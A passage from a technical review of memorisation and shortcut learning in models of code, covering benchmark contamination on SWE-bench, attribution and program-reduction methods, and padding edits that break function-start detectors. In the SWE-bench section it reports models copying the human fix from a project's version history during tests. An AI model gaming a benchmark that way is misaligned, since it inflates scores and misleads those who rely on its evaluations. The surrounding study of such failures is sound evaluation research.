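Accuracy fell most on names and text strings. Brackets and keywords are easy to predict in any file, but an unusual name is hard to guess unless the model was trained on a copy of the file. If a fifth to a quarter of the test files had copies, as the dataset's statistics roughly imply, the weighted average above means that the small network got about half of the names right in those files and 9% in the others. Some of that difference may arise because many of the copied files were configuration files with little variety, which are easier to predict.

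The gap between the two tests widened as Allamanis made the network larger. Duplicates can therefore distort comparisons between models, because a larger model may score higher by memorising more. The problem also affects JsNice and PHOG, which aren't neural networks.

Putting all of a project's files on the same side of the split reduced the share of test files with copies in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9% in one large Java dataset. But duplicates sometimes belong in the test set. JsNice restores readable names to scrambled JavaScript, and its users often submit code bundled with well-known libraries, so recognising those libraries is part of its task. Allamanis advises asking what data the finished tool will process, and removing duplicates if that data won't contain them. Removing duplicates doesn't fix other problems in vulnerability detection datasets, such as wrong labels and classes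 that simple word counts can partly separate.

### Training on deliberately wrong answers

Duplicates give a model the opportunity to memorise, but they don't show that it has the capacity to. Researchers can test that capacity by replacing some training labels with wrong ones. No rule about the code leads to the wrong labels, so a model that reproduces them must have memorised them.

Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models*, trained several models of source code on data with wrong labels. Code2vec, the method-naming model in Allamanis's test, fitted the training data almost as well with wrong labels as with the original ones. Code2seq, a related model, could not fit the wrong labels perfectly. When at least 75% of the labels were wrong, models for finding misused variables almost completely failed to learn to locate the bugs and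 marked every program as bug-free.

A good training score is therefore almost no evidence that code2vec has learned a rule. The experiment doesn't show that code2vec memorises when the labels are right, since a rule may then be easier to learn than a long list of exceptions. The models that had to memorise did show a sign of it on the test data, where they rarely predicted anything with high confidence.

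Memorisation and rule learning can also coexist in one model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sums for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although the training data never contained those sums. They learned the wrong answers only later, and by the end they reproduced almost all of them while still solving new problems almost perfectly. A model that can recite a benchmark answer may therefore also be able to work it out.

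### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Auditing a large language model is harder because its developer seldom publishes the training data. If the model's weights are public, researchers can measure its loss on a text. The loss tends to be unusually low for text the model was trained on. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) uses this method to compare older collections of bugs with 3,214 software projects from 2024, chosen because the models were unlikely to have trained on them. For closed models, auditors can usually examine only the answers.

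Most of these audits concern SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Each of its 2,294 tasks comes from a real problem report, called an issue, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. The projects are popular and their fixes are public, so the answers are likely to be in the training data.

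In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the file that needed changing, given only the project's name and the text of the issue, without the code or a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the real fix. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% of its answers correct.

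For comparison, Liang and colleagues gave the models other SWE-bench tasks, mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, and issues from seven popular outside projects such as NumPy and PyTorch. They also scored the models separately on issues whose text contained no file paths or import statements. The paper's summary gives 53% as the best result on outside projects, but its chart shows 56%. Averaging the chart's figures over the ten models gives:

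| Source of the issues | All issues | No paths or imports in the text |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Outside projects | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised particular tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second, because the models did about as well on newer issues from those projects as on issues from outside projects. If familiarity with the projects explained the high scores, it should have helped with the newer issues too.

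Even the first conclusion is open to other explanations. A model could name the right file without having memorised it. One issue concerns a scikit-learn class called `RidgeClassifierCV`, and a programmer who knows the library could guess that the fault is in the file for ridge models. The engineers who selected the Verified tasks favoured clear descriptions, which may explain why models score slightly higher on them than on the rest of SWE-bench. The faults behind newer issues may also be harder to locate, because the obvious faults in a mature project have already been fixed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several Verified issues that describe the fix, including the files to change. It also found models copying the human fix from the project's version history during the test, which raises the score without any memorisation.

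Reproducing text exactly is stronger evidence of memorisation than naming the right file. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked eight of the models to write them from the issue, the function's name and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the real fixed version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on issues from other projects. For o3-mini it was only 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified, although that model named the right file for 68% of the issues, so models that name files well evidently don't always recall the code word for word.

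In another test, the models received only the code just before each changed passage. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. This test had no comparison set, and some fixes are short enough to guess.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and contamination (the presence of benchmark problems or answers in training data).

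OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination by having GPT-5 question them. GPT-5 had each task's answer and 15 turns to draw out details from the model it was questioning. For the cases of strong contamination, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three tested models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a corrected validation rule when given only the task's identifier. The audit shows that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish the share affected.

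The flawed tests gave more direct evidence that memorisation was affecting scores. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the issue never mentioned. A model working only from the issue will almost always fail such a test, but it can pass if it has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly linked it to Django 4.1.

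This is evidence of reliance on memory because skill alone would rarely produce the required name, but it comes from a small and unusual group of tasks. On a well-specified task, a model can pass either by remembering the fix or by working it out, and the score is the same in both cases.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its researchers had found less contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best models' score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, mostly because of faulty tests or descriptions. The evaluation group Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". OpenAI favours new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for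 testing models, because material from public projects was not designed for that purpose.

### Problems newer than the model

Another way to avoid contamination is to test a model only on problems that appeared after its training. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Live and SWE-rebench keep adding recent issues for this reason. A model can't have memorised a fix that didn't exist when it was trained, though it may have learned a lot about the rest of the project. The protection is temporary, because developers can train later models on the published tasks. Fewer recent issues are suitable, and they may differ in difficulty from older ones. A lower score on new problems is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless other evidence shows that the two sets are equally hard.

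In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) test for recalled answers by comparing a model's performance on each task with its performance on a disguised version. They reworded the issue, consistently renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behaviour. For the last two steps, they ran the project's tests to confirm that working features still worked and that the bug was still there. A model that understands the code should perform about as well on the disguised version, while one that relies on remembered names and file locations should do worse.

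| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points, whereas rewording the issue lowered only one of the three scores, by 2 points. Scores may have dropped after renaming because the models lost a memorised cue or because the new names were less helpful. For example, Chen and colleagues renamed `QuerySet`, a Django class that represents a database query, to `LedgerSuite`, which would mislead a human reader too.

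The 110 newer tasks, all created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, help to separate these causes. If the disguise made code harder to understand in general, it should have lowered the score on these tasks too, but the score stayed the same. The disguise also increased the number of actions the model took by 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 8% on the newer tasks.

The unchanged score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score of 17.3% on 110 tasks means only 19 were solved. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which random variation could mask. The difference in effort is more convincing, although both results come from a single model.

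Taken at face value, the results suggest that between 6 and 14 points of these models' scores came from familiar surface patterns. That figure could be too low, since a disguised task still contains the same bug, and a model might recognise it from the description. It could also be too high if the new names were misleading. Every model kept most of its score on the disguised tasks. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which lost the least, compensated by searching more and took about twice as many actions as it had on the original tasks. All four models are small or older, so the effect on the strongest models of late 2026 may be quite different.

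## Attribution and input reduction: which parts of the input decide the output

Disguising a project's names lowers a model's score but doesn't show which names mattered. Researchers use attribution and reduction to try to find this out for a single prediction. Attribution scores each token or byte by its effect on the prediction. Reduction deletes parts of the input for as long as the prediction stays the same, and researchers then examine what is left. Researchers have applied both methods mainly to small models trained for one task, and none of the models in this section is a current large language model.

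### How attribution assigns scores

Scoring a byte by blanking it and measuring how far the model's confidence falls fails when either of two cues is sufficient alone. Suppose a detector reports a function start if it finds either padding before the address or a prologue after it. When both are present, blanking one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they determine the output.

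Integrated gradients, a method for researchers who have the network's weights, avoids this problem. It moves in small steps from a neutral input x′, often all zeros, to the real input x, and adds up how strongly the output f responds to each feature i along the way:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The either-or detector can be written as f = a + b − ab, where a is 1 if the padding is present and 0 if not, and b is the same for the prologue. The attribution formula then gives each cue a score of one half. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also needs the weights, passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant.

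Without access to the model's weights, researchers can only send it inputs and record its answers. LIME, the best-known method of this type, blanks random subsets of the features and fits a weighted sum of the features to the model's answers. Each feature's coefficient in that sum is its attribution score. LIME can reveal cues that are each enough to produce the same answer, because some of the random subsets remove both.

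### What a function start detector looks at

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argued that LIME suits machine code badly. A single weighted sum can't follow a network whose output changes abruptly near the input in question, and it treats neighbouring bytes as unrelated when they may belong to one instruction. Their method, also called LEMNA, creates 500 partly blanked copies of the input and fits a mixture of six weighted sums to the detector's answers. It also limits how much the weights β can differ between neighbouring bytes:

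Σⱼ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S

The method therefore tends to select whole instructions instead of isolated bytes. Finally, it takes the weighted sum that fits best around the original input and ranks the bytes by their weights. The fitted model's typical error in predicting the detector's confidence was 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for LIME.

Guo and colleagues used an attribution method to rank the input bytes of recurrent function start detectors, one for each optimisation level from O0 to O3. The detectors read up to 200 bytes at a time, and their precision and recall were all above 98.5%. When the five top-ranked bytes were blanked, the detectors kept their original answer in at most 25% of cases. When those five bytes were kept and the other positions were filled with random values, the detectors kept their original answer 85–90% of the time. A handful of bytes was therefore nearly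 both necessary and sufficient for the detectors' answer.

These examples show which bytes they were:

| Bytes before | Bytes from the reported start | Most influential | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5B 5D C3 (ends with a return) | 55 89 E5 (usual prologue) | The prologue | Yes |
| 8D B4 26 00 00 00 00 (filler) | 89 C1 8B 40 0C (copies a register, then loads a value) | The filler | Yes |
| E9 00 F9 FF FF (jump) | 31 ED 5E (start of `_start`) | ED 5E | Yes |
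| 8D 74 26 00 (filler) | 83 EC 1C (reserves stack space) | The filler | No |

The filler in the second and fourth rows is an instruction that copies a register onto itself and so does nothing. Compilers also use it to align blocks of code inside a function, and the error in the fourth row came from such a block. In another error, the detector mistook the byte after a return instruction for the start of a new function, although the compiler had put that return in the middle of a function.

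### Whether familiar rules are grounds for trust

Guo and colleagues saw the first two rows as a reason to trust the detector more, because it had learned rules that reverse engineers also use, which the paper calls "golden rules". But the examples show only that the detector uses a familiar rule, not that it has another way to decide when the rule fails.

The paper's own figures raise doubts. At O0, 95% of functions begin with the bytes 55 89 E5, so a rule that checked only those three bytes would have a recall of 95%. At O2 and O3, only 30% of functions fit the well-known rules, yet the detectors still found about 99% of all functions, so they must have used something else to find the ones that don't fit.

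The third row shows `_start`, a routine that build tools insert into nearly every program, always with the same opening bytes. Guo and colleagues count such patterns as new knowledge that the detector discovered, but the detector could equally have memorised them, since the programs came from the ByteWeight collection, in which Koo and colleagues later found many repeated functions.

The familiar rules would be grounds for trusting the detector only if it passed several tests. One is to overwrite the padding and check that the detector still finds the functions, which other researchers later did. Another is to insert filler or prologue-like instructions into the middle of functions and count the false reports. A third is to run the detector on functions that have neither padding before them nor a usual prologue, in programs that were built with other compilers and share no code with the training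 set.

Guo and colleagues tried to correct the errors. For each one, they made a few new training examples by replacing the five most misleading bytes with random values, then retrained the detector. False reports fell from 129 to 62 at O2, but only from 41 to 39 at O3. The new examples seem to have come from errors on the same test set used to measure the improvement, so the gain on unseen programs may be smaller.

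### Brackets and placeholders in VulDeePecker

VulDeePecker is a recurrent network from 2018 that looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Its preprocessing replaces variable names and numbers with placeholders such as VAR0 and INT0, so the network can't use the names as a shortcut. It also cuts each snippet to 50 tokens. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) found that attribution methods highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equality signs, which suggested to them that the network had overfitted.

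In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) used LRP to find the ten most influential tokens in each of the 39,757 training snippets, 26% of which were labelled vulnerable. INT1 was among them in 70.8% of snippets, an opening bracket in 61.1% and an asterisk in 47.2%. They concluded that the network relies on combinations of artefacts (accidental features of the dataset).

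These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. If a 50-token snippet contains five opening brackets, ten tokens chosen at random will include at least one of them 69% of the time. Arp and colleagues also point out that some buffer sizes occur almost only in safe snippets. A size of 32, for example, appears 116 times, 115 of them in code without a flaw. The network can't use this correlation directly because it receives a placeholder instead of the number. Warnecke and colleagues themselves warn against reading the highlighted placeholders as buffer sizes.

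The preprocessing provides a better argument, which doesn't depend on any attribution method. One of the flawed snippets copies 100 characters into a buffer that has room for 50. Once placeholders have replaced both numbers, nothing in the input shows that the copy is too large. If the network still classifies this snippet as vulnerable, its prediction must be based on something other than a comparison of the two sizes.

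Arp and colleagues also trained a linear classifier that uses only sequences of up to three tokens and has about one-eighteenth as many parameters as VulDeePecker. With both systems set to raise false alarms on 2.9% of safe snippets, the linear classifier found 96.3% of the vulnerable ones and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. A classifier can therefore score high on this dataset without following the program from one end of the snippet to the other. Arp and colleagues think VulDeePecker probably ignores longer-range structure, but this result doesn't prove it. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) later reported high scores from word counts alone.

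### When explanations disagree

Different attribution methods can explain the same prediction in opposite ways. For the snippet with the oversized copy, integrated gradients credited `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer. LIME credited `memmove`, which makes the copy, and counted `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A reader who saw only the LIME result might conclude that the network had found the flaw.

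Warnecke and colleagues compared six attribution methods on VulDeePecker. They removed the top-ranked tokens step by step and measured how much of the network's confidence remained. Lower remaining confidence means the method found tokens that matter more. They also ran each method three times and checked how many of its top ten tokens stayed the same.

| Method | Needs the weights | Remaining confidence (area under the curve) | Top ten shared between runs |
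|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | 0.57 | 45% |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.57 | 100% |
| LRP | Yes | 0.63 | 100% |
| LEMNA | No | 0.76 | 42% |
| Plain gradients | Yes | 0.86 | 100% |
| SHAP, a relative of LIME | No | 0.87 | 44% |

LEMNA did worse than LIME here, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Warnecke and colleagues used their own version of LEMNA, with three weighted sums instead of six, and didn't test function start detectors. But a method that explains one network well may not explain another well. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since plain gradients gave the same answer every time and were still among the least accurate methods.

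Warnecke and colleagues also found influential features that were not artefacts. In a network that classifies Android apps from their instructions, the most influential instructions in one malware family belonged to the method that intercepts text messages and phone calls. An analyst would want the classification to depend on these instructions, but they were identical in every member of the family, so the network might have memorised them.

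Attribution is most convincing when an edit to the program confirms it. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio et al., 2019) applied integrated gradients to a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs and classifies them as malicious or harmless. The network relied mostly on the file header rather than the program's code and data. Part of that header is left over from DOS, a 1980s operating system, and Windows ignores most of that part. Changing a few tens of header bytes could get malware past the network without changing what the malware did.

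Arp and colleagues made a similar check on two systems that identify a program's author from the source code. The data came from a programming contest in which 204 people had solved the same eight problems. Many contestants paste a personal template into every solution, including code they never use. Deleting the unused code from the test files left the programs' behaviour unchanged but lowered both systems' accuracy by 48%. When the systems were retrained on files without unused code, their accuracy was only 6–7% below the original level. The systems could learn from other evidence but had relied on the easier cue, like the networks in Shah and colleagues' simplicity experiments.

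### Deleting code until the answer changes

Input reduction is based on delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program to the smallest one that still crashes it. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) applies it to models of code. The paper's tool splits the program into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the program with each part removed. If the model's prediction stays the same, the tool continues with the smaller program; otherwise it tries smaller parts. It stops when removing any single remaining token would change the prediction.

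One of their examples is a method from an Android app, which code2vec had to name from its body:

```java
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState) {
    super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
    setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

Deleting single characters instead of whole tokens, the tool reduced it to this:

```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The first `onCreate` is the method name to be predicted, and it is hidden from the model. Code2vec still predicted it from the reduced code with 79% confidence. The original code supports that prediction well, because a method that calls `super.onCreate` is almost certainly overriding its parent class's `onCreate`. The reduced code only calls `onCreate` on an unknown object `s`, which is much weaker evidence. Yet the model's confidence was still 99% when `super` had been shortened to `s` and most of the other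 code remained.

The researchers reduced 1,000 correctly handled programs for each of two models that name methods, and 2,000 for each of two models that find misused variables. On average, the tool deleted this share of the tokens it was allowed to remove:

| Model | Task | Removable tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Code2vec | Naming methods | 62% |
| Code2seq | Naming methods | 61% |
| Recurrent network | Finding misused variables | 94% |
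| Transformer | Finding misused variables | 89% |

The last two figures need careful interpretation because the tool had to keep every occurrence of a variable, since any of them might be the answer. The reduced programs therefore still contained all the variables in their original order, which alone can reveal some errors. In one test program, for example, `mtime` had replaced the intended variable `name`, so the function used `mtime` before giving it a value. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour accept that such cues are often meaningful programming patterns, but they were troubled that nothing else in the function seemed to affect the models' predictions.

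Wang and Wang (2023), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, looked for the smallest set of whole statements that preserved a predicted method name, leaving the method's header intact. For code2vec and code2seq, these sets averaged between 12 and 19 tokens, about a fifth of the method. Code2seq correctly named one method `saveBitmapToFile`, and gave the same name when the body was reduced to little more than a command to close the file and a log message, "failed to save frame". The reduction had removed the call that compresses the image and writes it to the file.

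Wang and Wang then put other code around the key statements, including loops and conditions that had nothing to do with saving images. For each method name, they used the variants that kept the original prediction to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates programs. Each grammar covers hundreds of variants on average. Because they discarded the variants that changed the prediction, these counts don't show how often the prediction survives. They also worked only with methods from the training data, so the key statements might be triggering the memory of a particular method instead of a general shortcut.

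### What a short sufficient cue leaves open

Reduced programs look nothing like the code a model was trained on, so the model's predictions for them may reveal little about how it handles normal code. How serious this is depends on the task. Code2vec chooses from a very large list of names, so if it still predicts `onCreate` for a garbled fragment, that is unlikely to be chance. But if a vulnerability detector predicts "safe" by default, it will predict "safe" even for an empty file, and reduction reveals nothing about which parts of the input mattered.

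Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, dealt with part of the problem by deleting only complete grammatical units, so that every intermediate program remained valid. With the earlier tool, only about 10% of the candidates were valid. The new tool removed 20% more tokens on average and took half the time. The researchers also used the surviving tokens to choose where to alter the original programs, and caused wrong predictions for up to 65% of those programs. This is better evidence than the reduced programs alone, because it shows that the tokens also matter in programs of normal length. The reduced programs, though grammatical, are still unlike anything a programmer would write.

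A program may also contain several sufficient cues. When the tool deleted grammatical units from a method called `main`, code2vec kept its prediction on the remaining code, `void f(String args) {}`. When the tool deleted single characters instead, the remaining fragment contained the word `Main` from the method's body. Each result alone would suggest a different explanation. Wang and Wang likewise found more than one minimal set of statements in `saveBitmapToFile`. As with the either-or detector, what remains depends partly on what the tool deletes first.

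Finding that a few tokens are enough for a prediction does not show that the model ignored the others. In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) recorded the confidence of seven models while a tool reduced 1,000 programs for each. In 46–96% of the programs, depending on the model, at least one deletion left the prediction unchanged but shifted its confidence by 10 percentage points or more. The models had therefore been using the deleted tokens, even though they could make the same prediction without them. In one case, removing the keywords `throw` and `new` lowered code2seq's confidence from 86% to 75%. In another, removing a variable name and a dot raised it from 32% to 44%.

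Reduction therefore shows that a cue is enough for a prediction on a particular altered input. To show that the model depends on the cue, researchers also have to change it in the full program and leave the rest alone. Wang and Wang give an example of such a change in a full program. Code2vec correctly named a method `factorial` with 48% confidence, but when `n * f(n-1)` became `f(n-1) * n`, it gave a wrong name with 78% confidence.

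Unlike integrated gradients, reduction doesn't need access to a model's weights, so researchers could use it on commercial language models. The 2021 study needed about 350 attempts per method. The harder part would be deciding what counts as the same prediction when a model writes a paragraph of explanation instead of choosing a name.

### Influential lines and vulnerable lines

Vulnerability detection allows a more direct check, because the location of the flaw is often known. Suneja and colleagues, as summarised by Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, reduced code that a detector had flagged and checked whether the vulnerability was still there. Detectors often still reported a flaw after it was gone, so something else must have produced the report. Suneja and colleagues concluded that the models had picked up noise in the dataset.

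Detection Alignment, a measure from 2025, compares the lines of code that most influence a detector's prediction with the lines that are vulnerable. A detector can score well on accuracy but poorly on alignment if its correct predictions depend on the wrong lines.

A poor alignment score suggests that a detector uses a shortcut but doesn't prove it. Some flaws consist of a missing check, so no existing line is clearly the vulnerable one. To recognise an oversized copy, a detector also has to use the line that sets the buffer's size, which may be harmless in itself. The score depends on the attribution method too, as the conflicting explanations of VulDeePecker show. A detector can also score well while using a shortcut. One that flags every call to `strcpy`, a C function notorious for writing past the end of buffers, will often point to the right line, but it will still point to that line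 after a programmer adds the check that makes the call safe.

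## Altered compiler output: how function detectors fail in machine code

Attribution methods such as LEMNA identified filler and prologues as the bytes that most influence function start detectors. Researchers have checked this finding directly in three learned detectors by overwriting the filler, which never runs. They have also run the detectors on programs from unfamiliar compilers and compiler settings. Springer and colleagues cite a survey in which 30 of 61 methods for comparing compiled programs work function by function, so a missed function start also affects those methods.

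### How the three detectors find function starts

In *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks*, Shin, Song and Moazzezi (2015) trained the recurrent network that Springer and colleagues later rebuilt. It has a single hidden layer of 16 bidirectional units and reads raw bytes without a disassembler (a program that turns bytes back into instructions). They split 2,200 programs from the ByteWeight collection into 100,000 chunks of 1,000 bytes. Training took 80 hours, compared with 587 hours for ByteWeight.

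XDA, the transformer, also reads raw bytes but is far larger, with about 87 million weights. It can give each byte only one label, and Springer and colleagues found that its published training data put the "end" label on the first byte after each function. When two functions touch, that byte is also the start of the next one, and the data kept only the "end" label. Every function start that XDA learned from therefore had a gap before it, which can only have increased its reliance on padding. When Springer and colleagues moved the end label to the function's last byte and retrained XDA, its F1 score on their main test program rose from 76.51% to 86.98%.

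In *DEEPDI* (2022), Yu, Qu and colleagues presented DeepDi, a detector that has only about 50,000 weights and works on instructions instead of bytes. x86 instructions vary in length, so the meaning of a byte depends on where decoding begins. The bytes 83 FA 5C, for example, compare a register with a number. If decoding begins one byte later, FA is a complete instruction that turns off interrupts, and 5C is another that takes a value off the stack.

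DeepDi decodes an instruction at every byte and links instructions that could follow one another or that overlap. A neural network passes information along these links and classifies each instruction as real or not. To find function starts, DeepDi discards padding and any instruction that can be reached by continuing from the previous one or by a conditional jump. It treats every call target as a function start. A small recurrent network classifies the remaining candidates, using three instructions on either side of each.

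Padding can help DeepDi too. Yu and colleagues call it "a strong indicator of function boundaries" and partly blame its absence for many disassemblers' difficulty with one group of test programs. But DeepDi also uses call targets, which don't depend on padding.

### Random bytes instead of padding

Springer and colleagues trained the recurrent network and XDA on Windows programs built with Microsoft's Visual Studio compilers from 2010 to 2013. They used DeepDi as published. One test program was the Chromium browser's core library, built with the Clang compiler. Its 64-bit version has about 543,000 functions. The other was Conti, ransomware whose source code leaked in 2022. The researchers compiled it with Visual Studio 2022, and its 64-bit version has 662 functions. Memorised functions can hardly have influenced the Chromium results, because only 95 distinct functions appeared byte for byte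 in both 64-bit Chromium and the 64-bit training programs.

In 64-bit Chromium, the recurrent network reported 439,363 function starts, and 95% were correct. For about 354,000 of the correct ones, the file's exception-handling data shows which bytes form the prologue. Even after normalisation, only 39% of these functions had a prologue that also occurred in the training programs. The network was evidently finding many functions without a familiar prologue, so Springer and colleagues suspected that it relied on padding. This evidence was only suggestive, because a prologue with a familiar beginning and an unfamiliar ending would presumably have counted as new.

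To test this, they examined up to 20 bytes before each function, skipped any that belonged to the previous function, and replaced every CC byte with a random value. The table gives F1 scores for the 64-bit versions. SMDA is another tool with hand-written rules, and XDA is the version with corrected labels.

| Detector | Chromium | Chromium, random padding | Conti | Conti, random padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
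| Recurrent network | 84.66% | 18.99% | 97.15% | 41.44% |
| XDA | 86.98% | 11.50% | 95.14% | 39.22% |
| DeepDi | 97.00% | 65.71% | 98.31% | 88.99% |
| Nucleus, rule-based | 88.52% | 29.71% | 95.83% | 23.07% |
| SMDA, rule-based | 95.54% | 88.58% | 97.85% | 92.41% |
| IDA Pro, rule-based | 98.44% | 94.06% | 99.62% | 95.49% |
| Ghidra, rule-based | 92.48% | 92.27% | 95.99% | 92.18% |

On the 32-bit version of Chromium, the recurrent network did even worse, falling from 78.79% to 6.05%.

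Random bytes could lower a score by removing the familiar filler or by looking like code and causing false detections. The recurrent network's errors fit the first explanation better. In 64-bit Chromium, its correct detections fell from 415,810 to about 61,000, while its false detections rose only from about 24,000 to 37,000.

About 28% of the functions in 64-bit Chromium have no padding before them, so the edit did not change the bytes in front of them. The network found at most 40% of these functions, assuming that all its remaining correct detections were among them. In the 32-bit version, the same calculation gives at most 10%.

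The 32-bit version of Conti shows that the network had also learned patterns other than padding. Only 310 of its 722 functions have padding before them, yet the network found about 640 in the unedited file, so at least 330 of those had no padding. After the edit, the network's F1 score fell from 92.69% to 67.54%, a much smaller drop than in Chromium. This is probably because Visual Studio compiled both Conti and the training programs, so the network could still use other familiar patterns, few of which were available in code from Clang.

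Springer and colleagues think DeepDi did better because it works on instructions, and its handling of call targets probably also helped. Its rules may also explain why it still lost 31 points on Chromium. Random bytes often decode as ordinary instructions that continue into the next function. If DeepDi treats these instructions as real, it discards the true function start as a candidate unless a call refers to it.

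Unusual padding also occurs in real malware. Springer and colleagues mention wineloader, which fills the gaps between functions with C3, the return instruction. They could not tell whether its makers did this on purpose or used a rare compiler.

### Why Nucleus collapsed too

Nucleus finds function starts from a graph of the program's calls and jumps, without a neural network or any training. It lost about 59 points on 64-bit Chromium after the edit, although in theory the edit should have made no difference because padding is not part of that graph.

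Springer and colleagues read and debugged Nucleus's code and traced the fault to an earlier step, in which Nucleus decodes the file from beginning to end, starting each instruction where the previous one stopped. Ordinary padding is harmless because each CC is a complete one-byte instruction, so the decoder always reaches the next function at the right place. A random padding byte may begin a longer instruction that includes the start of the function.

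If the last random byte before the common prologue 55 48 89 E5 is 3C, Nucleus decodes 3C 55 as one instruction, because 3C begins a comparison that uses the next byte as a number. Calls to the function then appear to point into the middle of that instruction. To correct this, Nucleus moves the function's start to the next instruction, at 48, which is one byte too late. Each such error counts as both a miss and a false alarm, which is consistent with precision and recall falling to similar levels, 28% and 32%.

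An experimental mode that follows jumps and calls instead of decoding the bytes in order did only slightly better, because it later returns to the bytes it skipped. Removing that step improved precision but left too much of the code unexamined.

A low score after an edit to the padding therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector has learned a shortcut. The recurrent network and XDA can't fail the way Nucleus did, because they never decode instructions. But nobody can read their rules in the source code, so the case that they learned shortcuts rests on how their errors change with the padding and the compiler.

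### Retraining on random padding

An obvious remedy is to randomise the padding in the training programs as well, so that it no longer predicts anything. Springer and colleagues tried this with the recurrent network and got these F1 scores:

| Test program | Original padding | Random padding |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, 32-bit | 0.91% | 3.06% |
| Chromium, 64-bit | 36.21% | 37.83% |
| Conti, 32-bit | 79.28% | 79.17% |
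| Conti, 64-bit | 75.20% | 76.25% |

They concluded that training a recurrent network to handle both kinds of padding isn't straightforward, and questioned whether it can recognise function starts without relying on the padding. The Conti scores suggest that it can, because the retrained network scored almost the same whatever the padding contained. But it did fairly well on code from Visual Studio and badly on code from Clang, so retraining seems to have replaced one surface pattern with others that are specific to a compiler.

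XDA's results are harder to explain. After retraining on random padding, it scored about 2% or less on both programs, even though it had done well on the validation programs used to check it during training. It may have memorised functions from the training programs. Only 19% of the functions in the 64-bit training collection are distinct after normalisation, so the validation programs probably shared many functions with the training programs. XDA could have recognised those functions without learning anything that applied to Conti.

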